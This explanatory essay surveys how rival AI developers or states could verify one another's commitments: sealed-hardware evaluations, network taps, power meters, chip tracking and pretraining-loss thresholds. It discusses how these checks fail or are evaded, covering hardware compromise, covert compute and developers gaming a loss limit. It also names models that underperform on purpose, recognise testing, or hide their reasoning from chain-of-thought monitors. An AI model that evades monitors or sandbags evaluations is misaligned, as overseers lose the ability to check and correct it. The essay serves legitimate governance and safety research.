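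Anthropic came closest because it names the version it tested. But some of its results on dangerous abilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also have to trust the company that the named version is the one they are using.

The study measures what companies show the public, so a low score isn't evidence of deception. A company may keep careful private records that it could show a rival under an agreement. Abraham and Bucknall also note that one person did the scoring, so another might have judged some cases differently. That is unlikely to change the main result, since no company came close to offering a full check.

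The missing link is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. But Replicate reports the fingerprint itself, so a rival would also want a signed statement from the hardware. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that comes close to this. It runs a model in a sealed environment and publishes a policy that anyone can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its hidden instructions.

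With a service like that, B could check any machine it can reach as an ordinary customer. B would miss any model that A runs only for its own staff, which is a reason to monitor whole data centers too.

A fingerprint of the whole system would also change whenever A fixed a spelling mistake in the hidden instructions. If every change required a new approval, A could hardly maintain its product. Abraham and Bucknall suggest sorting changes by their effects. A large shift in ability or in how often the model refuses requests would require a full new evaluation. For a smaller drift in behavior, A would have to update its documents, and for a change to a part such as a filter, it would have to log the change within a set time. Their numerical thresholds are only examples.

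Rivals could instead repeat the sealed test after every change. The 2024 trial suggests that people's time is the main expense, and the rivals would need to approve the test code only once. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes running automated tests at regular intervals during training, which could warn both sides before the model is finished.

### What a pass proves

Like a zero-knowledge proof, a signed result shows only that a system got a certain score, not that it is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute says independent evaluations give a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities.

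The choice of questions matters most, but it is harder to judge when the questions are secret. B might test for the wrong danger, or write questions so easy that any model would exceed the limit, forcing A to stop. Running the same questions on B's own model would not show that they are fair, because B could have prepared its model for them. It would be better for a neutral expert to review the questions, or for each side to supply half of them. Because the signed statement contains the questions' fingerprint, B could not replace an unfair set later if A complained.

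The result also depends on how hard the tester tries to draw out the model's ability. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of its attempts. One attempt will probably make it look harmless, but the chance of at least one success is 40 percent in ten independent attempts and more than 99 percent in 100. A model may also do much better with tools or extra time to reason, so an agreement has to specify how many attempts the tester gets and which tools the model can use.

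Secret questions make it harder for a developer to train a model for a particular test, but they can't stop the model from recognizing that someone is testing it.

Testers could learn more by examining the model's internal calculations as well as its answers. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed a sealed test that gives an auditor limited access of this kind, according to Tinfoil (2026), which provides the platform. The auditor can record some of the model's internal activity or alter it to see what changes, while the environment controls what data leaves. Between rivals, this access would also increase the risk of collateral disclosure, because the internal activity contains information about how the model works.

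A developer could also keep submitting new versions until one passed. Trask and colleagues cite a leading AI company that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking site and then published the best one. If each version of an unsafe model independently had a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, 27 attempts would give the developer a 75 percent chance of at least one pass.

The public log can expose this tactic if it also records failures. In the system that Trask and colleagues describe, whoever hosts the sealed environment can switch it off, so a developer that hosts it could stop a test that seemed to be going badly. The log should therefore record when each test starts, and the rivals should agree in advance how to treat a test that never finishes.

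### Whose chip would both sides trust?

Trust in every signed statement depends on the company that made the chip. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for each chip's public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a real chip. A rival that obtained the manufacturer's certification keys could certify an ordinary computer as sealed hardware. The other side would then load its secrets into a machine that the rival could read.

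Trask and colleagues argue that the owner of the data center and the chipmaker would have to work together to break the seal. A nonprofit testing a company's model may consider that unlikely. It is a much more serious possibility between states, because a government might be able to order both companies to cooperate.

American companies designed the processors in all of these trials. China would therefore have to trust keys those companies issued, and it is already suspicious of their products. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in a chip made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The United States would surely have the same doubts about a Chinese chip.

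Open software only partly solves this problem. Both sides can read and rebuild most of the programs in a sealed environment, but the chipmaker keeps the lowest layers secret. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are identical for every user, so a data center's owner cannot alter them to attack one customer. But the chipmaker could still have put a weakness in every chip.

Rival companies have an easier choice, since OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, could both use a third company's chips in a data center that neither owns. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, so its rivals would probably ask for its model to be tested elsewhere.

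Researchers have broken secure hardware before, so neither side should rely on the manufacturer's assurances alone. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, current products offer limited protection against skilled attackers with physical access to the machine, and signed statements from inside a data center controlled by a hostile state would probably not be enough.

One remedy is to run the test on several devices from different manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because a single broken device can leak them. As an invented example, if an attacker had a 10 percent chance of breaking each of three devices, independently of the others, it would have a 0.1 percent chance of being able to forge the same result on all three, but about a 27 percent chance of getting the secrets from at least one.

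Physical isolation would reduce that second risk. The rivals could put the devices in a shielded room with no network connection and let the result out only through a simple display. A broken device could still copy the model or the questions, but it would have no easy way to send them anywhere. After the test, both sides could watch workers destroy every part that might have stored data.

Neither rival should control the test room alone. If A hosted the test, it might break into the hardware to read the questions or forge a pass, and if B hosted it, B might steal the weights. Stealing the weights would be worse, since B can write new questions but A cannot make a stolen model secret again. So A would insist on hosting unless guards from both sides watched the room, which could perhaps be in a third country. The guards would also need to control what went into the room. In the British-Norwegian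 warhead exercises, inspectors remained unsure partly because they knew too little about the host's building.

The two sides could choose chips at random from ordinary commercial stock, as warhead inspectors would choose their instruments, and take some apart to check for tampering. The workshop report suggests other protections, including enclosures that record any attempt to open them, openly published hardware designs, and sensors that measure a machine's power use from outside. Tampering would still be possible, but a cheater would have to defeat all of these protections without leaving a trace.

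A guarded room would suit a test before release, when the rivals need to examine only one model, but it could not hold the thousands of chips that serve the model to customers afterward. Those chips would stay in A's own data centers, where B would have to rely on ordinary sealed hardware or send inspectors to pick machines at random. The inspectors could bring encrypted copies of the models on those machines back to the room, where a trusted device would compare each copy's fingerprint with that of the model that passed the test.

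## Monitoring computing hardware

Testing in a guarded room covers one model at a time, but rival B would still need to know what else developer A's data centers are doing. Most research on that problem focuses on computing hardware, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, along with buildings, cooling and electricity. Few companies can make those chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML builds the machines that print the chips' finest circuits.

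Finding the hardware does not show how it is used. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that training a model for social benefit requires the same chips as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in their code and data. A verifier therefore needs to account for the chips and also find out what they ran.

### Shavit's design

Shavit proposed a way to do both without showing the verifier any weights or training data. It has three parts:

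1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory. The weights change throughout training, so a snapshot is a fingerprint of the training run at that moment.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When inspectors find the hash of a snapshot on a chip, the developer supplies the hash of the matching record. The two sides then check securely that training according to that record would have produced the snapshot.
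3. Countries that make chips track them through the supply chain, so that nobody can build up a secret stock and understate its total.

If inspectors find that every snapshot from a random sample of chips matches a permitted training run, and that no chips are missing, a forbidden run is unlikely to have taken place. Inspectors could use the same records to check compliance with limits on the amount of computing, the kind of data, the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, or the finished model's test scores.

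Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many of them without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. Because of those chips, the system could reliably detect only training runs above a certain size. The design also does nothing about a forbidden model once it exists, because its owner can copy it and run it on ordinary hardware.

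### Six layers of evidence

Shavit's snapshots depend on the chip's own security features, which rivals may not trust. Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find other sources of evidence. They divide the problem into checking the work a party declares and checking that it does no undeclared work in known or hidden data centers. They propose six layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance on its own.

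| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip ran | Both sides must trust the suppliers, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Physical measurements, such as power use, to compare with declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
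| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between their accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information that a state gathers for itself | Other countries cannot easily check it |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of six layers misses half of all violations. If the layers fail independently, all six miss the same violation once in 64 cases, or about 1.6 percent of the time. If the three technical layers share a flawed component and always fail together, they count as one layer, and the system misses one violation in 16. A second tap from the same factory may therefore add less than a well-protected whistleblower would.

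The layers that rely on people could be ready first. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Inspectors can also visit data centers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as deployable now, though only as an occasional check.

### From a workload to an answer

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the working draft on AI treaties, shows how several of these layers could fit together. Its author, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the rivals are states with the best hackers and will never trust the same complex chip. The equipment would attach to existing data centers and ideally cost less than 1 percent as much as the hardware it monitors.

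Suppose A has promised to run only approved models, and a customer sends one of them a question.

1. The question reaches A's chips through a cable fitted with a network tap. The tap hashes all the data that passes, in small batches, without interpreting any of it.
2. The hashes go to B through an optical fiber. A splitter in the fiber sends the same signal to A, which recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the data to confirm that B is receiving nothing else.
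3. A keeps the original data, or a way to reproduce it, and a list of which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. B later picks some of the hashes at random. A delivers the matching data to an isolated room inside its own data center.
5. The room contains at least three small computer clusters. A trusts one, B trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the declared model on the question again, and compares the result with the recorded reply.
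6. If the clusters agree, the room releases an answer in a format that both sides approved in advance, such as a list of the hashes that passed.

If A cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the model's new reply differs from the recorded one, or the clusters disagree, the two sides investigate. B's cluster could deliberately cause a disagreement to send out one bit of information, so the draft calls for a limit on the number of such faults.

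Repeating a large model's work takes powerful chips, which are too complex to inspect fully. In the draft, a simple computer that one side trusts gives the powerful chip the question, then compares the chip's reply with the recorded one. The chip never receives the recorded reply, so a tampered chip can't just copy it.

The tap has to satisfy both sides too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the only shared parts are passive optical components, such as fused-glass splitters, which both sides can examine. The researchers expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The device monitors only the connection between a data center and the outside world, so it would not directly prevent undeclared work inside. It is meant to make it impractical to get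 the results of that work out unnoticed, which requires guards and sensors to ensure that the center has no other connection.

Much of the technology already exists. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange uses taps to record trading traffic, and that optical splitters are available in large numbers. Unlike a stock exchange, however, rivals monitoring each other's hardware would have to worry that a hostile government built the taps.

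### How many samples are enough

B can rely on spot checks, as with other fingerprinted records. If 1 percent of the recorded workloads are not what A declared, B has about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one by checking 300 at random (1 − 0.99^300). The draft gives results for other sample sizes.

| Random samples | Chance of catching a 1% violation rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% violation rate |
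|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

To have a 95 percent chance of detecting a violation, B needs to sample about 3/p workloads, where p is the share that break the rules. The total number of workloads hardly matters. The draft estimates that 200,000 AI chips might answer 17 billion requests a day. If 1 percent of requests broke the rules, 300 samples would work as well for a data center of that size as for one a thousandth as large.

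But 1 percent of the work of 200,000 chips is roughly the work of 2,000 chips. If that work continued for months, it could be large enough to matter under Baker and colleagues' definition, which starts at thousands of chips. To detect the work of 200 chips with the same confidence, B would need 3,000 samples, or 100 a day for a month.

The calculation also assumes that every check detects a false record. If re-running the work exposed only half of them, and 1 percent of records were false, 300 samples would have a 78 percent chance of catching at least one. If one honest workload in 10,000 failed its check, 300 samples a day would produce about 11 false alarms a year.

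Some of the draft's checks would use AI inspectors to judge what a model was being used for, such as whether it was helping with a fraud. Two readers who commented on the draft online expect these inspectors to raise so many false alarms that verifiers would stop taking them seriously. This is a strong objection to rules about how people use a model, but it matters less for a promise to run only approved models, because checking a model against a list requires no judgment.

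Sampling also reduces the computation needed for zero-knowledge proofs. According to the draft's calculations, ten processors working at the speed of zkLLM, a 2024 system, could generate proofs for about 1,100 requests a day to a model with 13 billion parameters. If all the proofs were valid, B could be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.28 percent of the day's requests broke the rules. With such proofs, the rivals might not need the isolated room, but researchers still have to find a practical way for proofs to reproduce the rounding errors of AI chips exactly.

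### Running the same work twice

Those rounding errors, which depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, are also a problem for the isolated room. For example, if a chip keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a large model received the same input 1,000 times, with its random choices turned off, and produced 80 different outputs.

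Their method measures whether the differences are small enough to be rounding errors. A language model gives every possible next token a score, ℓ. Many systems then add a random number, g, multiplied by a setting called the temperature, T, and choose the token with the highest total:

z = ℓ + T × g

If the prover and the verifier generate their random numbers from the same starting value, or seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. When they don't, the verifier calculates how far the recorded token's total falls below that of its own choice. If the verifier's token has a total of 7.31, a recorded token with 7.30 probably reflects a rounding difference, but one with 4.30 is suspicious. The verifier combines these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with results from honest runs.

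In experiments, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish an honest provider from one that had rounded its model's weights to 4 bits each to save computing power. A second version, which compares the model's internal values, needed only two tokens. Checking a reply takes less computation than generating it, because the verifier can process all the recorded tokens at once.

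Small changes were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the normal differences between two types of Nvidia chip partly hid a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. Honest mistakes could also cause false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that made its models' answers substantially worse for weeks before anyone found it. Under an agreement, a rival might have thought those answers came from an unapproved model.

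Exact matching would remove most of this uncertainty. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reproduced a model's calculations down to the last bit for several types of Nvidia chip without using identical hardware. The verifier has to know details such as the software version and how many requests the chip processed together. Rounding errors then provide evidence of which hardware and software did the work.

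The demonstration covered inference (running a finished model) and used a small model and slow software. A critic of the draft accepted that inference is repeatable but doubted that training is. Monitoring training also requires tapping the much heavier traffic between chips. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for training are ready.

### Tests on real equipment

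A tap is useful only if it can keep up with the network. In *Network Traffic Hashing*, the engineering firm Amodo tested whether an ordinary server could hash data arriving at 400 gigabits a second, a common speed in AI data centers. At that speed, a link can carry 595 million of the smallest packets each second. Two different packets would then get the same hash by chance after about nine seconds on average if hashes were 64 bits long, but after about 1,200 years if they were 128 bits, so Amodo treats 128 bits as the minimum.

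The server kept up with packets of 1,500 bytes or more, which Amodo considers a realistic size, but not with the smallest packets. A specialized network processor reached only about 162 gigabits a second. The newest links run at 1,600 gigabits a second, and Amodo says keeping up with them would be difficult with current hardware.

The results are less encouraging for a deal between rivals. The two fastest methods in the test are secure only against someone who doesn't have their secret key, but in Cankaya's design A would need the key because it must recompute every hash. The one ordinary hash function tested needs no key, but it reached full speed only with 9,000-byte packets, which AI data centers do use for large transfers. Storage could also be a burden, since a link at full speed carries about 4.3 petabytes a day, and A must keep that data or be able to reproduce it.

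Amodo is now combining network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is preparing to let outsiders attack a complete system. According to its paper *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Lucid is installing its equipment on 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute that uses them for everyday work. The system is meant to confirm where the chips are, whether their activity matches the declared job, and which model they have loaded. Lucid builds and repairs the system, and the institute plans the attacks without showing Lucid the plan beforehand. They have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails.

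The project will last 18 months, and Lucid says the result will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". Nobody yet knows how to scale the equipment from two servers to 100,000 chips. Lucid also cites a progress report in which Amodo judged that the algorithms had advanced well but that physical security, the installation of taps and the security of the computers that repeat the work were behind schedule. Attacks on systems that re-run work had not begun. Lucid and Amodo both have an interest in the field's success, which makes these admissions more credible.

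### What a power meter can show

Power meters are attractive because they can sit outside the computer, where its owner cannot alter their readings through software. Every calculation uses energy, so a data center's electricity use should set an upper limit on the computing it could have done. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested how tight that limit is when the owner wants to deceive the verifier.

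One study calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computing that a power reading cannot rule out, as a share of the machine's capacity over the same period. On Nvidia A100 chips, the upper limit for β was 1.16. It can exceed 1 because the study measures capacity for one number format, and the chip handles some others faster. In an experiment, two runs used the same energy but differed in the amount of computing they did by 0.41 of the machine's capacity, so the true value of β lies between 0.41 and 1.16. Power readings alone are therefore weak evidence of how much computing a machine has done, because the energy needed for one operation varies too much.

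More information about the work lowers the upper limit, as the table shows. Each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Upper limit for β |
|---|---|
| The total energy used and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy needed to repeat the declared work under the same conditions | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work resembles the AI workloads in the study | 0.071 |
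| The chip was active throughout | 0.059 |

The lower figures are not yet achievable in practice. To repeat the work under the same conditions, the verifier must know the chip's clock speed, and no ready method can confirm it against the owner's wishes. Without a confirmed clock speed, repeating the work leaves β at about 1. All the figures also assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work took place.

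The measurements came from single chips of one type and used the chip's own energy counter, not an external meter. The study gives no limit for a whole data center, where thousands of chips share power and cooling. The upper limits are conservative, though, because they combine several worst cases that may never occur together.

Baker, who led the work on the six layers, also co-wrote this study. It shows that the sensor layer would not be enough on its own if it measured only power. Lucid aims to estimate computing from power with an error of 10 percent or less on standard benchmarks. Meeting that target would not contradict the study, because standard benchmarks are not designed to mislead the meter.

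### Which promises this supports

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists three claims that such systems could support: that a group of chips runs only an approved model, that the chips do only inference, and that a training run follows an agreed plan.

The tools are closest to supporting the approved-model promise. B can sample recorded replies and have them checked in the isolated room to confirm that the declared model produced them. This would also cover models that only A's own staff use, if they run on monitored chips.

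An inference-only promise requires more, because A has to account for all of a group's activity, not just the samples that are replies. The line between inference and training is also becoming less useful. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. The rivals would have to agree on whether the promise allows chips to be used to generate attempts for a training run elsewhere.

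A promise to give notice of training runs is easier to check than a promise about the data and code used in them. If B knows how many chips A has and can account for most of their time, it can tell whether A has failed to declare a large run. Confirming which data and code A used requires either repeating parts of the training or a cryptographic proof, and neither method is ready for the largest models.

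### What monitoring gives away

Hashes hide the content of A's work but not the amount. If the tap produces one hash for every batch of data, B can see when the data center is busy, and perhaps when a training run begins and ends. Power readings would show the same pattern. B could also get a good estimate of A's total capacity from the number of taps and monitored buildings.

A could hide the schedule by adding meaningless hashes during quiet periods to keep the sending rate constant. B would then have to let A identify the meaningless ones in the isolated room. Capacity is harder to hide, because B cannot confirm that all the chips are accounted for without learning roughly how many there are.

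A also has to decide how much to tell B about what each hash represents. If A labels the hashes, for example as "reply to a customer" or "file download", B can choose its samples well but learns how A divides its computing between kinds of work. Without labels, B would have to ask for longer stretches of data to be sure of getting a complete record, so A would have to bring more of its secrets into the room.

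### Chips outside the system

None of these tools can detect work in a data center that has no taps or sensors. When a reader raised this problem, Cankaya agreed that the design needs a trusted way to track chips and said the solution was more political than technical.

*How to Catch a GPU* compares three tasks: monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding existing chips that are not monitored. It predicts that the third will fail first as dangerous models come to require less computing. So few factories make the chips that governments could track every new one, but older chips are already scattered. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

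Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of them, although it was not meant to include smaller sites. Satellites can reliably detect data centers that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

If rivals tracked every new chip, they would have to search for existing ones only once, when the agreement began. They would benefit from starting to track chips before they agree on any limits, because each year's untracked production makes the later search harder.

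### Why computing is a weakening stand-in

A limit on training compute makes sense only while more computing reliably produces a more capable model. Shavit noted in 2023 that nobody could reliably predict a model's practical abilities from the amount of computing used to train it. Better algorithms further weaken the connection between computing and capability each year.

As an invented example, suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to develop today, and that number falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it would take about 11,000 chips, which satellites could probably still find. After three years it would take about 3,700, which satellites might miss. After five years it would take about 400, which is below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to monitor.

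The rivals could lower the limit each year to keep up, but a lower limit would cover many more companies, universities and ordinary projects. Monitoring would then cost more and reveal more, and undeclared chips would be harder to find.

A promise to run only approved models would last longer, because it depends on which model is running, not how much computing went into it. It would still fail if a party could run a dangerous model on a few undeclared chips.

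## Capability thresholds and how rival labs measure them

A limit on training compute becomes less useful as algorithms improve, so rivals may prefer to score the model itself. Both sides would have to get the same score when they calculate it. The score would have to track what models can do, and a developer should not be able to change it without changing the model's abilities. The side being checked would also want to prove its score without revealing the model.

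In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly discussed one candidate measure, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Both companies published their own figures, but Anthropic doubted that a limit could be based on loss alone.

### Loss and perplexity

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach it to solve problems and follow instructions.

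Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing the same for every other token in the test text, the tester averages the negative natural logarithms:

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N

N is the number of predictions, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. L is the loss, also called log-perplexity, and perplexity is e^L.

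Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.25, "like" 0.8 and "chocolate" 0.5. The negative logarithms are 1.39, 0.22 and 0.69, so the loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

Better models have lower losses, so a promise to stay below a capability limit would be a promise to keep the loss above an agreed number.

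### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss figures on November 22 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The figures show the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's codebase that the company kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

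Pachocki acknowledged that the figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent. The company still withheld a good deal. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would have shown rivals how efficient OpenAI's methods are.

Pachocki also proposed "common limits", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Developers would promise not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. At the rate of progress since February, OpenAI's models would pass through that range in less than seven weeks, compared with 11 months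 at the earlier rate.

Developers now rely heavily on monitoring models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. Pachocki and others at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models with a lower loss are better at reasoning without writing anything down, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought would miss more of their reasoning. This gives rivals a reason to watch loss even if nobody can say which abilities appear at which level of loss.

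On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a broader proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. The limits could loosen over time, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They also say that pausing work on its most capable models in September put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, and that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind.

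As Constantin notes, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening offer, but a rival could not yet accept the proposal or check compliance with it. The negotiators of the 150-kiloton test limit chose a number that barely constrained the United States, and AI companies could also choose a limit that barely constrains them.

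### Anthropic's reply

OpenAI disclosed its loss curve without waiting for a promise in return, and Anthropic responded within two weeks. On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve "in kind" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and offered to work on shared measures. Both curves are self-reported, and neither company has a way to check the other's.

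Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss could therefore take effect before a developer finishes the model. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), oaoage's AI-written Japanese summary of the post, lists the three drawbacks he sees. Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. A limit on loss would also push them toward more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

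To support the first drawback, he compares loss with a capability index called AECI. This appears to be Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. The differences among OpenAI's models are larger.

| OpenAI model | Approximate pretraining loss | Capability index |
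|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that the loss must stay above 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same problem over a longer period. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all the progress came from later stages of training.

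Loss might have been a better measure than compute in 2026. Mowshowitz points to a huge improvement in pretraining between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and quotes a commenter from METR who prefers loss because it also reflects gains in efficiency. But he reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

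OpenAI's chain-of-thought study supports Kaplan's third drawback. It found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which would help them hide their intentions. If a loss limit led developers to use more reinforcement learning, it might weaken their ability to monitor models, which the limit was supposed to protect.

According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track overall capability together with the ability to evade monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and others and keep cooperating with outside evaluators. He accepts that the evidence is still preliminary.

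### Why the two curves don't match

oaoage reports that only the slopes of the loss curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own code. A loss of 0.8 on easy code may reflect less ability than a loss of 0.9 on difficult code.

The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 100 characters equally well, each with a total loss of 20. If the first model splits the text into 25 tokens and the second into 40, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.5. A shared limit of 0.7 per token would then stop only the second company, although the models are equally good.

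Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives 0.2 for both. OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment would not be hard and that they had not yet made a specific proposal. Davidmanheim still objects that a good-faith proposal should not make the other side explain why the rule needs adjusting to be fair. Without the adjustment, even the slopes could be misleading, because splitting the same text into more tokens reduces both the loss per token and the amount by which it falls.

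### Gaming a loss limit

Companies usually want their models to score well on tests, but a capability limit may give them a reason to score lower. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a developer could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about.

Suppose a model has a loss of 0.66 and the agreed minimum loss is 0.70. Its developer programs it to take 5 percent of the probability from every prediction and spread it over nonsense tokens. Each correct token now gets 95 percent of its earlier probability, so the loss rises by −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to 0.71, and the model passes. It still ranks sensible tokens in the same order, so a user who always gets the most probable token would notice no difference. At OpenAI's recent rate of progress, reducing loss by 0.05 takes about four months.

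A verifier who saw the model's probabilities would catch this trick, but a developer could use a subtler one and make the model slightly worse only on the kind of text in the test. Davidmanheim replied that loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, but agreed that a developer could trivially sabotage it on a particular dataset. An honest developer's model could also appear more capable than it is. If it had accidentally memorized 2 percent of the test text, a true loss of 0.70 would be measured as about 0.686, and the model would fail.

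Stein-Perlman also objects that a limit on finished models lets research continue. A company could stay within the limit while discovering better training methods, and capabilities could then jump as soon as the limit ended or a rival stole the methods. This objection applies to any capability threshold and is one reason to measure the research as well as the model.

### Measuring the research instead

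In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power among activities. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own figures and said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated a slowdown. A few days earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), had called for embedded evaluators to make such commitments verifiable.

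AI's contribution to research is hard to measure with one number. *When AI builds itself* reports that a typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If rivals agreed to stop when AI had made research five times as fast, Anthropic would be over the limit if speed were measured by merged code, but not if it were measured by the staff poll.

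A fixed task gives a more repeatable result. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Two rivals could run the same task on their models and compare the results, though a model could underperform on purpose.

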